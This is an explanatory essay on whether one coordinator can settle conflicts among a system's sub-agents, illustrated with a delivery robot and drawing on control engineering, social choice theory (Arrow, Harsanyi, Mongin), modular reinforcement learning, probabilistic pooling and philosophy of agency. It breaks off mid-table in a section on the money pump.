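# Central and distributed control: can one coordinator settle conflicts among a system's parts?

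## What does it mean for one controller to settle conflicts among a system's parts?

Many complex systems have parts that push toward different outcomes. Hunger and fear pull an animal in different directions. Modules in a robot compute conflicting steering commands. In a team of language-model agents (programs that use an AI text model to carry out tasks), one agent may work to finish quickly while another looks for faults. But an animal has only one body and a robot one set of wheels, so the system has to turn competing demands into one course of action. A designer can give that job to a single component. Alternatively, the parts can respond to what they each detect and influence one another, with no component in charge.

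A *sub-agent* is a part of a larger system that selects or requests actions to serve a purpose of its own. Its *purpose* is whatever its behaviour works to bring about. A purpose in this sense doesn't require wishes or feelings. A thermostat has one because it switches the heating on and off to hold a room at 20 degrees. A purpose can be stated more precisely as a ranking of outcomes or as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. A *coordinator* is a single component that receives the sub-agents' requests and decides what the whole system does. Under *distributed control*, the parts act on local information and influence one another, and no component decides for the whole.

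Researchers in several fields have approached this question. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, described complex systems as subsystems nested within subsystems, and extended the term "hierarchy" to cases where no subsystem has authority over another. Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) presented the mind as a large collection of simple specialised agents. Minsky (1988), in *ONR Final Report 1988*, argued that such agents would clash over limited resources without other agents to manage them. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, built a robot from layers of behaviour that run in parallel, with no central control within any layer.

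### A robot with three sub-agents

The running example is a small delivery robot that can take any of three routes to carry parcels from a depot to a customer. One of its three sub-agents tries to deliver fast, another to save battery, and the third to keep clear of people. Route A goes straight over a hill. It is the fastest route but uses the most battery, and a few people walk along it. Route B runs on flat ground through a crowded market. It is a little slower than A and uses the least battery. Route C takes the long way round, along a canal. It is the slowest route and almost empty, and it uses more battery than B but less than A.

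The speed sub-agent ranks the routes A, B, C. The battery sub-agent ranks them B, C, A, and the clearance sub-agent ranks them C, A, B. Each puts a different route first, and the robot can take only one.

Real robots also have conflicting goals. Brooks gave the example of a robot that has to reach a place as quickly as possible while conserving power, and he added that a goal's importance often depends on the moment. For a robot that checks railway track, getting off the rails when a train approaches matters far more than inspecting the next ten ties, but the robot still has to keep its balance as it moves away.

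### Purposes, information and resources

People use the word "conflict" for situations that call for different remedies. In a conflict of purpose, the sub-agents may agree on every fact about the routes and still rank them differently, so more data will not help.

In a conflict of information, the parts serve the same purpose but give contradictory information. Suppose two modules both exist to keep the robot clear of people, but the camera module reports an empty market while the rangefinder module reports a crowd. Brooks noted that a robot's sensors will often give inconsistent readings, sometimes through ordinary error and sometimes because the robot is using a sensor in conditions that don't suit it. Minsky (1988) gave a mental example in *Papert's Principle*, an excerpt from his book. A system that judges which of two things is "more" contains one agent that responds to height and another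 that responds to thinness, and for some objects the two give opposite answers. Minsky's remedy was to let neither agent win and to look for help elsewhere in the system. Better evidence would resolve a conflict of this kind without compromising either part's purpose.

The third case is competition for a resource. Dirza, Varadarajan and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures*, studied oil wells that share a limited supply of gas, which operators inject to lift the oil. Giving more gas to one well leaves less for the others. A larger supply would end the conflict without changing any well's objective.

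Two thought experiments help to tell these cases apart. The first gives every sub-agent the same data; if the disagreement disappears, it was about information. The second then duplicates the scarce resource; if that ends the disagreement, it was about the resource. Mixed cases are common, and the robot is one. Its speed and battery sub-agents clash only because they share a set of wheels, and with a robot each they could take routes A and B respectively. But if the clearance sub-agent's purpose concerns the people in the market, and not just their distance from this one robot, sending a second robot down route B does not resolve its conflict.

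### What a coordinator can do

A coordinator may settle conflicts by commanding the parts directly. Frost and Nieße (2026), in *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints*, describe the pure form of this, in which a single controller with information from the entire system acts on all of its components. In a robot built this way, a planner picks the route and the three sub-agents only supply data. In the extreme case they hardly count as sub-agents, because they no longer push for any outcome.

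Arbitration is more modest. The coordinator chooses one of the actions the parts propose, without changing the parts' purposes. In Brooks's design, a higher layer can suppress a lower layer's output and replace it with its own, while the lower layer keeps running. A rule of precedence is enough for this, and the coordinator does not have to work out how much the losing side loses. For example, the clearance sub-agent might win whenever a person is within two metres, and the speed sub-agent otherwise.

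Aggregation combines the purposes into one ranking or utility function and uses it to guide action. The result can be an option that no sub-agent ranked first. One module of Brooks's robot does this on a small scale. It treats each obstacle the sonar detects as a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance, adds a pull toward the intended heading, and steers in the direction of the sum. The same robot aggregates within this module and arbitrates between layers. For the delivery robot, aggregation would mean scoring each route on time, power and crowding and adding up the scores. Somebody would have to decide how many extra minutes of travel are acceptable to avoid a crowded street.

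Finally, a coordinator may choose no actions at all and only set rules or prices. In one of the schemes that Dirza and colleagues tested, the coordinator learns a single fact from the wells, their total gas use, and sends back a single number, the price λ. It updates the price by

λ(next) = max[0, λ(now) + K × (total use − limit)],

where K is a fixed positive constant. The price rises while the wells together use more than the limit, falls while they use less, and never drops below zero. Each well then adjusts its own intake until a little more gas would earn exactly what it costs. When the price stops moving, no reshuffling of the gas among the wells would raise the total profit. The coordinator has settled how much gas the wells use together without deciding how much any one of them gets, so it is a coordinator only in a thin sense.

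These roles differ a good deal in how much the coordinator must know. Commanding everything in detail requires knowing nearly everything, but a coordinator can direct a system without modeling its workings. In *A generic fixed-point iteration-based hierarchical control design* (2021), which applies its method to a cryogenic plant, the coordinator sends target values to the subsystems and receives cost-function values back, without access to their internal equations.

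### From full central control to full independence

Industry works mostly between the extremes. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual arrangement in refineries, power stations and chemical works. Each local controller controls one part of the process. It reads a sensor, compares the reading with a target called the set point, and moves a valve or motor to close the gap. A supervisory controller requests data from the local controllers and sends them set points. Suppose two reactors draw steam from a boiler that cannot supply both at full heat. The supervisory controller can lower one reactor's set point, while that reactor's local controller still controls how far the valve opens. NIST adds that splitting production into modules this way reduces the effect of a single fault on the whole.

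Engineers call this arrangement a "distributed control system" because the controllers are spread around the plant. But a supervisory layer sets the controllers' targets, so the plant as a whole has a coordinator and does not run under distributed control as defined above.

The same plant could stand at any of these points:

- One controller reads every sensor and sets every valve.
- A supervisor sets targets, and local controllers pursue them.
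- A central component sets only limits or prices, and local controllers choose their own targets.
- Neighbouring controllers exchange measurements and adjust to each other, with nothing above them.
- Each controller looks after its own component and communicates with no other.

Frost and Nieße reserve "distributed" for controllers that communicate with their neighbours, and call those that do not "decentralized". Other writers use the two words interchangeably, which matters when comparing claims. NIST's guide describes small installations that are close to the far end of the list. In these, a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer, runs a process such as part of a car assembly line, generally without a central control server.

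There is no sharp boundary between central and distributed control. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a range from one or a few leaders directing everything to no fixed leaders, with many gradations in between. A system can also move along this range. *Holonic Graceful Transitions Across Centralized, Decentralized, Distributed, and Local Control* (2026) proposes a local power grid that switches between modes and uses central coordination when the whole grid needs consistent decisions. Being able to switch is useful because of a trade-off that *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (2026) describes for local energy markets. In theory a central controller finds the best overall solution, but the computation becomes unmanageable as the number of devices grows, and the whole system depends on one component. Local controllers avoid that dependence but may produce a worse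 overall result.

### Harmonising before action and correcting afterwards

When a conflict is settled matters as much as who settles it. The robot can compare the routes before it leaves the depot, or it can set off over the hill and turn back when the battery runs low. Control engineers make a related distinction between feedback, which responds to an error that a sensor has already measured, and feedforward, which responds to a disturbance before it causes an error. Some conflicts can't be corrected after they occur. In an example from NIST, a rail control centre stops a train before it enters a section of track that is flooded or occupied by another train.

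Dirza and colleagues compared the schemes on a laboratory rig that imitates three undersea oil wells with a shared gas supply. They tested each scheme under the same gradual changes in the wells and averaged three runs. Under the price scheme, gas use substantially exceeded the limit once it began to bind, about 25 minutes in. This happened because the price rises only after total use has passed the limit, and the price loop must run at least five times slower than the local controllers to keep the two from interfering with each other. In a second version, the controllers of certain wells switched from their own objective to holding the shared limit whenever total use exceeded it, which quickly brought use back under control. In a third scheme, each well received a share of the gas, its controller reported the value of a little more gas, and the shares shifted until those values were equal.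 The wells stayed within the limit throughout because their shares were fixed before the gas flowed.

Settling the matter beforehand also earned more here. The share scheme earned the most and the price scheme with the emergency override came second, while pricing with a safety margin below the limit earned less than a simple split into equal thirds. If left undisturbed for long enough, however, the price scheme reaches the same best allocation as the share scheme, with or without the override, though adding a safety margin can cause a lasting loss. The share scheme can also handle only as many common limits as each unit has valves or other inputs to adjust, whereas prices can cover any number.

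Conflicts can be settled in advance without a central coordinator. In the same study, the share scheme acts beforehand and can run between neighbours, each comparing the value it places on extra gas with the value the next one does. The price scheme, which does not act beforehand, needs a central component to set the price.

A controller can act beforehand without harmonising the parts. If the robot arbitrates at the depot and picks route A, the three rankings still differ as much as before and will conflict again on the next trip. Only aggregation produces a single ranking that also covers later choices.

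### What would count as evidence

The claim that one coordinator *can* harmonise the parts' purposes before the system acts needs different evidence from the claim that a system *must* have a coordinator to act coherently.

A proof that a consistent way of combining purposes exists could support the first claim, as could a working system that does better with a coordinator than the same parts do without one. A proof that no method of combining purposes meets some set of reasonable conditions would count against it. So would measurements showing that the coordinator's advantage disappears as more parts are added or as its information becomes outdated.

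The second claim is easier to refute, because a single clear counterexample would be enough. The counterexample must involve parts with conflicting purposes and no coordinator, even a hidden one. A swarm of identical robots with the same goal does not qualify, because it shows only that parts can pool information without a centre. A price-setter is a coordinator that is easy to overlook, and a designer who tuned the parts to fit together before the system ran has already done much of a coordinator's work.

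A good comparison changes only the control arrangement, as the gas-lift experiment did. Frost and Nieße say that researchers have discussed these architectures at length but have implemented and compared very few of them. Their own work on a neighbourhood power grid under cyber attack suggests that the better arrangement may depend on the task. Detectors that each watched one component were better at finding false data than a central detector with data from the whole network. However, a central controller can reassign a compromised unit's work to another unit, while local controllers often know too little about the other units to do so.

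It is also unclear what "better" means. For wells, total profit is a natural measure, but the robot has no equivalent. To call route B better for the robot as a whole, someone must already have weighed speed against battery and crowds, and whether anyone can do that properly is part of the dispute. We can still call an outcome a failure, without any weighing, if all three sub-agents rank it below every route. They would do so if the robot went back and forth between the hill and the market until the parcel was late, the battery was flat and people were crowding round it.

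## Can conflicting purposes be combined into one consistent purpose?

A designer who would rather not weigh speed against battery and crowds could let the delivery robot's three sub-agents vote on the routes, two at a time. As before, speed ranks the routes A, B, C; battery ranks them B, C, A; and clearance ranks them C, A, B. Speed and clearance both put A above B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Speed and battery both put B above C, so B beats C by the same margin. A consistent ranking would then put A above C, but battery and clearance both put C above A, so C beats A. Each route loses to one of the others, so the votes produce no overall winner.

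The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. In a cycle, the majority has no consistent ranking even though each sub-agent does, so the order of the votes decides the result. If the robot compares A with B and then compares the winner with C, it ends up on route C. If it starts with B and C, it ends up on A, and if it starts with A and C, it ends up on B.

### Arrow's theorem

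A cleverer voting rule might seem to be the answer. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He listed conditions that one might expect of any method for combining rankings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them in their modern form. Restated for sub-agents, they are:

- Unrestricted domain: the method gives a result for every possible combination of the sub-agents' rankings.
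- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every sub-agent ranks one option strictly above another, so does the combined ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no sub-agent whose strict preferences the combined ranking follows in every case.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the combined ranking of two options depends only on how the sub-agents rank those two.

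If there are more than two options, no method meets all five conditions. There are 13 ways to rank three routes when ties count, so three sub-agents can present 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 combinations. Arrow showed that any method that gives a combined ranking for all 2,197 breaks at least one of the other four conditions.

Majority voting breaks the second condition. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, breaks the last. Suppose three voters rank four options ABCD, BACD and BACD, with four points for first place and one for last. B gets 11 points and A gets 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 and A wins, although every voter still ranks A and B in the same order as before. A voter who favours A therefore has a reason to misreport. Each of the robot's routes has one first place, one second and one last, so the Borda count produces a three-way tie.

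A rule of precedence meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship. If the clearance sub-agent always decides and the others only break its ties, the robot ranks routes consistently, but the clearance sub-agent is a dictator in Arrow's technical sense. This is a more serious objection in politics than in robotics, where a designer may be happy to always put safety first.

Arrow was thinking about people, and his conditions may not all suit the parts of one agent. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that they don't suit a person weighing several moral values, because a value, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options in only one way. A method for weighing values therefore doesn't need to handle every combination of rankings. The same could hold for a sub-agent with a fixed purpose. But a fixed purpose can still produce different rankings of the same routes in snow and in sunshine,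 so the method must handle many combinations, if not all 2,197. Majority voting fails even on the robot's one set of rankings.

Some sets of purposes avoid the problem. Suppose the sub-agents are choosing how fast to drive, and each has an ideal speed and ranks other speeds lower the further they are from it on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, majority voting then always produces a ranking, with the middle voter's ideal at the top. The robot's three routes can't be arranged on a line like this, because the middle option would never be anyone's last choice, and each route is last for one of the sub-agents.

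### Scores without a common unit

Rankings leave out how much each sub-agent stands to gain or lose, so the next thing to try is scores. Suppose each sub-agent scores the routes from 0 to 10:

| Sub-agent | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Battery | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Clearance | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The totals are equal. If the programmer of the speed module uses a scale from 0 to 20, its scores become 20, 12 and 0, the totals become 26, 22 and 16, and route A wins. Doubling the battery scores instead makes B win, and doubling the clearance scores makes C win. Each doubling changes a sub-agent's units without changing its purpose.

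The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still applies to scores of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that the impossibility remains if each party's scores can be stretched and shifted separately without changing their meaning. Measuring every party's gains and losses in a common unit removes the impossibility, and a coordinator can then add up the scores. Being able to compare the parties' levels is also enough, because a coordinator can then pick the option whose worst-off party has the highest score. That rule does not help in the table, since every route leaves some sub-agent on 0.

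One way to try to create a common unit is to fix every sub-agent's best option at 10 and its worst at 0. The scores in the table already follow that rule, which has two weaknesses. It treats the worst case for the battery, perhaps a few per cent of charge, as equal to the worst case for clearance, which could be an injured pedestrian. It also makes the result depend on options that nobody would choose. For example, a fourth route, D, might take all day and score 5 with each of the other two sub-agents. If the gap in speed between C and D is four times the gap between A and C, the speed scores for A, B and C become 10, 9.2 and 8. The totals for the original routes become 16, 19.2 and 24, so adding a route that the robot will never take breaks the tie in favour of the canal.

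Designers of learning agents face the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and in a modular agent each module has its own reward. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had each module report a value for every possible action, and a coordinator took the action with the largest sum. That works if one person wrote all the rewards on one scale. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf. If two programmers wrote the modules separately and the wolf module's rewards are several times larger, a coordinator that adds values will almost always choose avoiding the wolf over eating. In their test, multiplying the wolf module's reward by ten lowered such an agent's score.

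Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, had already shown that no change to the arithmetic would fix this in general. They argued that modules with different, possibly conflicting goals describe practical problems more realistically than modules that share a goal. They treated the modules as voters and the actions as candidates. They added *scale invariance* to conditions like Arrow's, so that multiplying one module's values by a constant must not affect the choice. With three or more actions, no coordinator can meet all the conditions.

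Their alternative was to treat arbitration as scheduling. A coordinator that decides when each module has control does not have to compare the strength of their preferences, and the designer has to state the trade-off openly. A schedule for the delivery robot might give urgent parcels to the speed sub-agent and late-evening trips to the battery sub-agent. Scheduling is workable for a robot that makes many trips, but less useful for a single irreversible choice. The designer also still has to weight the purposes, by setting each sub-agent's share of time. Like any arbitration, scheduling leaves the robot with three purposes instead of combining them into one.

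### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In a positive result, the economist John Harsanyi (1955) proved that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities (plus, at most, a constant) if three assumptions hold. Skalse and Abate (2024) summarise these assumptions in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. First, each party has a utility function and judges a gamble by its expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Second, the group has its own utility function and judges gambles in the same way. Third, whenever every party is indifferent between two gambles, the group is indifferent too.

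By the last assumption, the group's expected utility for a gamble depends only on the parties' expected utilities for it. If two gambles are mixed half and half, each party's expected utility for the mixture is the average of its expected utilities for the two gambles. The same is true of the group, because it also uses expected utility. A function that always preserves averages in this way is linear, so the group's expected utility is a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities.

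If the robot's coordinator handles risk consistently and is indifferent whenever all the sub-agents are, it must therefore act as if it had fixed exchange rates between speed, battery and clearance. The theorem does not determine those rates. With equal weights the three routes still tie, and any extra weight on clearance sends the robot along the canal. If somebody doubles the speed sub-agent's units, halving its weight restores the earlier choice, so the weights provide the common unit that the sub-agents lack. The two assumptions about the coordinator still allow a negative weight. Ruling that out requires the coordinator also to prefer an option whenever some sub-agents prefer it and none prefers the alternative.

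Harsanyi avoids Arrow's conclusion because he starts with utilities, which carry more information than rankings, and considers only one set of utilities at a time. A critic can still reject Harsanyi's second assumption and argue that a fair coordinator should consider how benefits are spread as well as their weighted total.

The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose the robot could leave its usual route to take a shortcut over a drawbridge. If the bridge is down, the robot crosses quickly among crowds of commuters, which scores +9 for the speed sub-agent and −11 for the clearance sub-agent. If the bridge is up, the robot makes a long detour through empty streets, which scores −11 for speed and +9 for clearance. The speed sub-agent's forecast gives an 80% chance that the bridge is down, so its expected score for the shortcut is 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 11 = 5. The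 clearance sub-agent's forecast gives an 80% chance that the bridge is up, so its expected score is also 5, and both sub-agents favour the shortcut. But the two scores add up to −2 whether the bridge is up or down, so a coordinator that weighs them equally will reject the shortcut whatever probability it uses.

Philippe Mongin, a French economist and philosopher, proved in the 1990s that this is a general difficulty. If the parties' beliefs and values both differ enough, a coordinator with one set of probabilities and one utility function can follow every unanimous preference only by adopting all of one party's beliefs and values. Mongin called agreement like that in the drawbridge example "spurious" because the two sides reach it through contradictory beliefs, so it is a poor reason to take the shortcut. It is better to settle the facts first, by giving both modules the same forecast, and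 then combine their purposes. This is easy inside one robot but harder when the parts have learned separate models of the world that no one can readily merge.

### Who sets the weights

Someone outside the sub-agents usually has to combine their purposes. In Simpkins and Isbell's design, the agent's author writes a separate reward for the coordinator. In their example of a rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf, the reward is 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf, and 0.5 for each step on which the rabbit avoids the wolf without eating. The coordinator learns which sub-agent to put in charge in each situation without comparing the sub-agents' own scores. Simpkins and Isbell concede that it is not obvious how to write such a reward, and they suggest thinking of it as the score in a video game.

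Their agent does pursue one overall purpose, but that purpose comes from whoever wrote the coordinator's reward. It isn't derived from the modules' rewards, because the coordinator's reward need not be related to those. In Arrow's terms, as they point out, the coordinator counts as one more module, and the design drops the condition that no module always determines the outcome.

The choice is more contentious when the purposes belong to people. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to the training of language models on feedback from many human raters. Mishra concluded that no voting rule could combine the raters' preferences and meet all of Arrow's conditions, and recommended that developers publish the rule they use. The argument applies only if raters are restricted to rankings. A developer can avoid this limit by asking for ratings on a common scale,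 but must then justify giving one person's "very harmful" the same weight as another's.

### Rules that no single reward can express

Engineers often prefer rules without weights. They may want the robot to put clearance first and consider speed only when two options have equal clearance, or they may want to protect whichever sub-agent is doing worst. Skalse and Abate asked whether a standard reinforcement-learning reward, a single number that depends only on the current state and action, can express such rules. They compared *policies*, which specify how to choose an action in every state, possibly at random. They proved that if any single reward ranks all policies in the order a rule requires, then some fixed weighted sum of the original rewards does too. A single reward therefore cannot express any rule that is not equivalent to a weighted sum.

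No weight on clearance, however large, reproduces a strict priority, as the scores in the table show. If the robot always takes route A, it averages 6 for clearance and 10 for speed. If it takes C on 60.01% of trips and B on the rest, it averages 6.001 for clearance and about 2.4 for speed. Strict priority ranks the second policy higher because of the extra 0.001. With a weight of 1,000 on clearance, that advantage adds one point to the weighted sum, but the lost speed subtracts 7.6, so route A ranks higher. A weight of 10,000 would rank this pair correctly but would fail for another mixture with a still smaller clearance advantage.

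Max-min, the rule that protects the worst-off sub-agent, fails for a different reason. It conflicts with Harsanyi's assumption that the group judges gambles by expected utility. Each route on its own leaves one sub-agent on 0, but a robot that takes each route on a third of its trips gives every sub-agent an average of 5.33, so max-min ranks this mixture above all three routes. No weighted sum can do that, because a mixture's weighted score is an average of its routes' scores, and an average cannot exceed the highest of them.

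Skalse and Abate found the same for threshold rules, such as "keep the average battery score above a set level, then go as fast as possible". The exceptions are trivial cases. A priority order is expressible if all the rewards rank the policies identically, in exactly opposite orders or not at all. Max-min is expressible if the same reward is the lowest under every policy.

These results apply only when the reward must rank all policies correctly, including bad ones. If a designer only needs one behaviour to rank highest, and that behaviour always takes the same action in the same situation, some reward will achieve this. Skalse and Abate use the stricter test because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank mediocre ones correctly too. They also describe special-purpose learning algorithms that handle several of these rules directly. A strict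 priority order is a complete and consistent ranking of policies, so a system can have one consistent purpose that no single standard reward can represent.

### Sub-agents as probability distributions

The parts of a neural network don't come with utility functions, so it is hard even to state the problem of combining their purposes. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) represent each sub-agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. They draw on active inference, a theory in which an agent predicts the outcomes it acts to bring about, so a high probability also represents a preference. Combining sub-agents then means pooling their distributions, and there are two standard ways to do this.

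Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities, P(o) = Σ βᵢPᵢ(o), where o is an outcome, Pᵢ is the distribution of sub-agent i and the weights βᵢ add up to one. Logarithmic pooling raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results together and rescales them to add up to one:

P(o) = (1/Z) × Π Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ,

where Z is the rescaling factor. An outcome that one sub-agent considers nearly impossible keeps a fair share under linear pooling and loses most of it under logarithmic pooling.

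The welfare of a sub-agent, in this model, is the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the outcome that occurs. Its gain from joining the group is

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ],

that is, its expected log score when the pool governs what happens, minus its expected log score when its own distribution does. Lee and colleagues asked when every member can gain at once.

Suppose two equally weighted sub-agents assign probabilities (0.09, 0.90, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.90, 0.09) to three outcomes. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the square roots of their probabilities, giving (0.03, 0.90, 0.03), then divides by the total of 0.96 to get (0.03125, 0.9375, 0.03125). With natural logarithms, each sub-agent's expected log score rises by 0.04, from about −0.358 to −0.318. Compared with the first sub-agent's own distribution, the pool moves probability from the first outcome to the other two. Most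 of it goes to the middle outcome, which this sub-agent scores much higher than the first, and this gain outweighs the loss from the probability that goes to the third. Linear pooling gives (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), which leaves the middle outcome's probability unchanged and makes the outcome each sub-agent scores lowest five times as likely. Each sub-agent's expected score falls by about 0.09.

The loss under linear pooling is unavoidable. Lee and colleagues rewrite the gain as

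Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ),

where H, the entropy, measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL measures how far the pool lies from the sub-agent's own distribution and is never negative. A weighted average of distributions is at least as spread out as its members are on average. Averaged over the members, then, the first two terms cannot come to more than zero and the last can only subtract, so it is impossible for some to gain while none loses. In the example, entropy rises from 0.358 to 0.394 under linear pooling and falls to 0.277 under logarithmic pooling.

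With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling fails as well. The pooled probability of an outcome always lies between the probabilities the members give it. If one sub-agent gives the first outcome a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.9, the pool at equal weights gives it 0.79. The first sub-agent gains about 0.08, since an outcome it already favoured has become more likely. The second loses 0.25, since the same outcome is now less likely than under its own distribution. If the two favour opposite outcomes, both lose. With a third outcome, a compromise can benefit both.

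Lee and colleagues proved only that such groups exist, and they also proved that for some sets of sub-agents, no choice of weights lets every member gain. If the delivery robot's three sub-agents each give their favourite route a probability of 0.6, their second 0.3 and their last 0.1, the three log scores for any route add up to log(0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1), about −4.02. When each acts on its own distribution, their expected scores add up to −2.69. No choice of weights for the pool can raise the sum above −4.02, so at least one sub-agent must lose, and at equal weights each loses 0.44. In the example where both gained, the two sub-agents shared a favourite outcome and differed only about the rest.

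### Is log-probability a measure of welfare?

All these results depend on treating log-probability as welfare. Lee and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that training adjusts a language model to maximise the log-probability of the text it sees. The choice also fits how networks combine information. Most end with a step called softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities, and adding several components' scores before that step amounts to logarithmic pooling.

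This is a good reason to describe training in terms of log-probability, but a weaker reason to say that a component is better off when a likely outcome occurs. A weather model that gives rain a 90% chance is no better off when it rains. The idea that predictions express preferences comes from the theory of active inference. Someone who doesn't think that theory applies to neural networks can accept every proof and still deny that the results are about welfare.

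The measure also rewards certainty. A sub-agent's expected log score is highest when the pool puts all its probability on that sub-agent's likeliest outcome, rather than when it matches the sub-agent's own distribution. In the example with three outcomes, a pool certain of the middle one would give each sub-agent a gain of 0.25, about six times the gain from logarithmic pooling. That makes sense if the 9% on another outcome is only imprecision. But the 9% may be part of the purpose, as with an animal that should spend most of its time feeding and some of it watching for predators. Welfare should then be highest when the pool matches the sub-agent's own distribution. On that measure, any departure from that distribution is a loss, so sub-agents with different distributions can't all gain from being combined, however many outcomes there are.

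The baseline is also open to question. Δᵢ compares membership of the group with a world in which sub-agent i has full control, but the robot's speed sub-agent has never controlled the wheels alone. Theories of bargaining instead use the outcome when the parties reach no agreement as the baseline. Any of the three routes would be a gain for all three sub-agents compared with the robot going back and forth until its battery runs out.

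A decomposition of this kind is not evidence that a network contains those parts. Lee and colleagues proved that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different sub-agents whose logarithmic pool is the original. They present their framework as a mathematical baseline and do not claim that its components correspond to identifiable circuits or personas in a trained model. They also constructed cases in which a sub-agent gains by joining a group while one of its own smaller sub-agents loses, so a gain for the whole does not guarantee a gain for every part.

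## Must an agent have a single purpose in order to act as one?

The delivery robot can take only one route at a time, even if nobody has found a way to combine its three purposes. That doesn't show that it needs a single purpose, since a coin toss would also send it down one route. Philosophers who defend the unity of agency make the stronger claim that behaviour counts as an action only if it comes from the agent as a whole, not just from whichever part happened to win.

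### From inner conflict to inner government

Plato's *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930) contains an early argument that a mind has parts. Socrates considers people who are thirsty but refuse to drink. He argues that one thing cannot act in opposite ways towards the same object, at the same time and with the same part of itself. When an archer pushes the bow away and pulls it closer at once, for example, one hand pushes and the other pulls. So whatever urges the thirsty people to drink must differ from whatever holds them back. Plato calls these two parts appetite and reason, and adds a third, spirit, which feels anger. His example is Leontius, who passes some corpses at a place of execution, wants to look, fights the desire, and finally runs up to them cursing his own eyes. Leontius's anger opposes his appetite, so Plato concludes that spirit and appetite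 are separate parts.

This argument divides the soul into parts, and Plato unites them only by adding a ruler. He thinks reason should rule, with spirit as its ally, because reason is wise and looks ahead for the whole soul. He also wants the parts to consent, and calls a person temperate when all three agree that reason should rule. Reason is therefore a coordinator, but the argument that separated it from appetite may also apply to reason itself. Someone can see good grounds both for taking a job and for turning it down, and if that conflict splits reason into parts, those parts need another ruler.

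The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard bases unity on a practical need instead. Her *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) replies to Derek Parfit, who had argued that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time. She asks what makes a person one agent even at a single moment, and gives two answers. The first is that a person has only one body. Korsgaard discusses patients whose surgeons have cut the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain. If the halves sent contradictory orders to the limbs, neither would achieve anything, so they have to reach agreement somehow. The second answer is that people who are deliberating look for reasons to act on one desire or another, rather than waiting to see which is strongest, and in doing so they treat some way of choosing as their own. Korsgaard thinks this is true even if the strongest desire in fact always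 wins.

She applies the same argument to a person's unity over time. Careers and friendships take years, so a person who wants them has to cooperate with their own future self. In her words, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead."

Korsgaard compares a person to a state. A group with a shared history and territory becomes a state when it adopts a way of resolving conflicts and making decisions. This requires a procedure, but not a single ranking of outcomes, and perhaps not a coordinator. She says patients with divided brains normally behave like anyone else because the halves find other ways to communicate. For example, when the left half turns the head to look at something, the right half feels the tug and looks too. She also accepts that groups can form agents, and that the human body is the basic unit of action only given present technology.

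Her later book *Self-Constitution* (2009) goes further, arguing that a person's action has to come from the person's inner constitution. Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, explains the argument with a political example. If a Canadian commentator demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology, one private person has spoken. If the foreign minister makes the same demand, Canada has made it, because Canada's constitution gives the minister that role. In Korsgaard's view, a desire that moves the body directly is likewise only a force at work inside someone. People who followed each impulse, with no general principle for choosing, would not be agents at all. She adds that some constitutions unify a person better than others, and that following the moral law does so best.

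Garnett objects that unity may be a merit in an agent rather than a condition of being one. Some agents are unified and others are not, just as some are clever and others stupid. "Unity" also has several senses. A republic that deliberately separates its powers is disunited in one sense, but that doesn't make its constitution defective.

One of Korsgaard's examples of disunity is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study, goes for a walk, enters a bookshop, follows a friend to a bar and goes home with a headache, having finished nothing. Garnett replies that Jeremy consistently follows a single principle of doing whatever he most wants at that moment, so having a single principle of choice doesn't guarantee effective action. A conscientious person with three serious projects could also have an evening like that. People also don't always need a general principle to act. Garnett borrows a case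 from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a mother concludes that she has better reason to give up her child for adoption but can't bring herself to do it. It would be odd to deny that keeping the child was her action.

Korsgaard's argument from the body is harder to reject, but it supports only the claim that the parts need some way to settle what the whole will do.

### The money pump

Decision theorists have a different argument for unity, based on the cost of inconsistency. The robot's majority votes on pairs of routes ran in a circle. Suppose the robot needs a permit for its route, holds one for C, and can swap permits for a fee that each sub-agent counts as a loss of 1 point. With the scores from the earlier table, the votes go as follows:

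| Swap offered | Speed | Battery | Clearance | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
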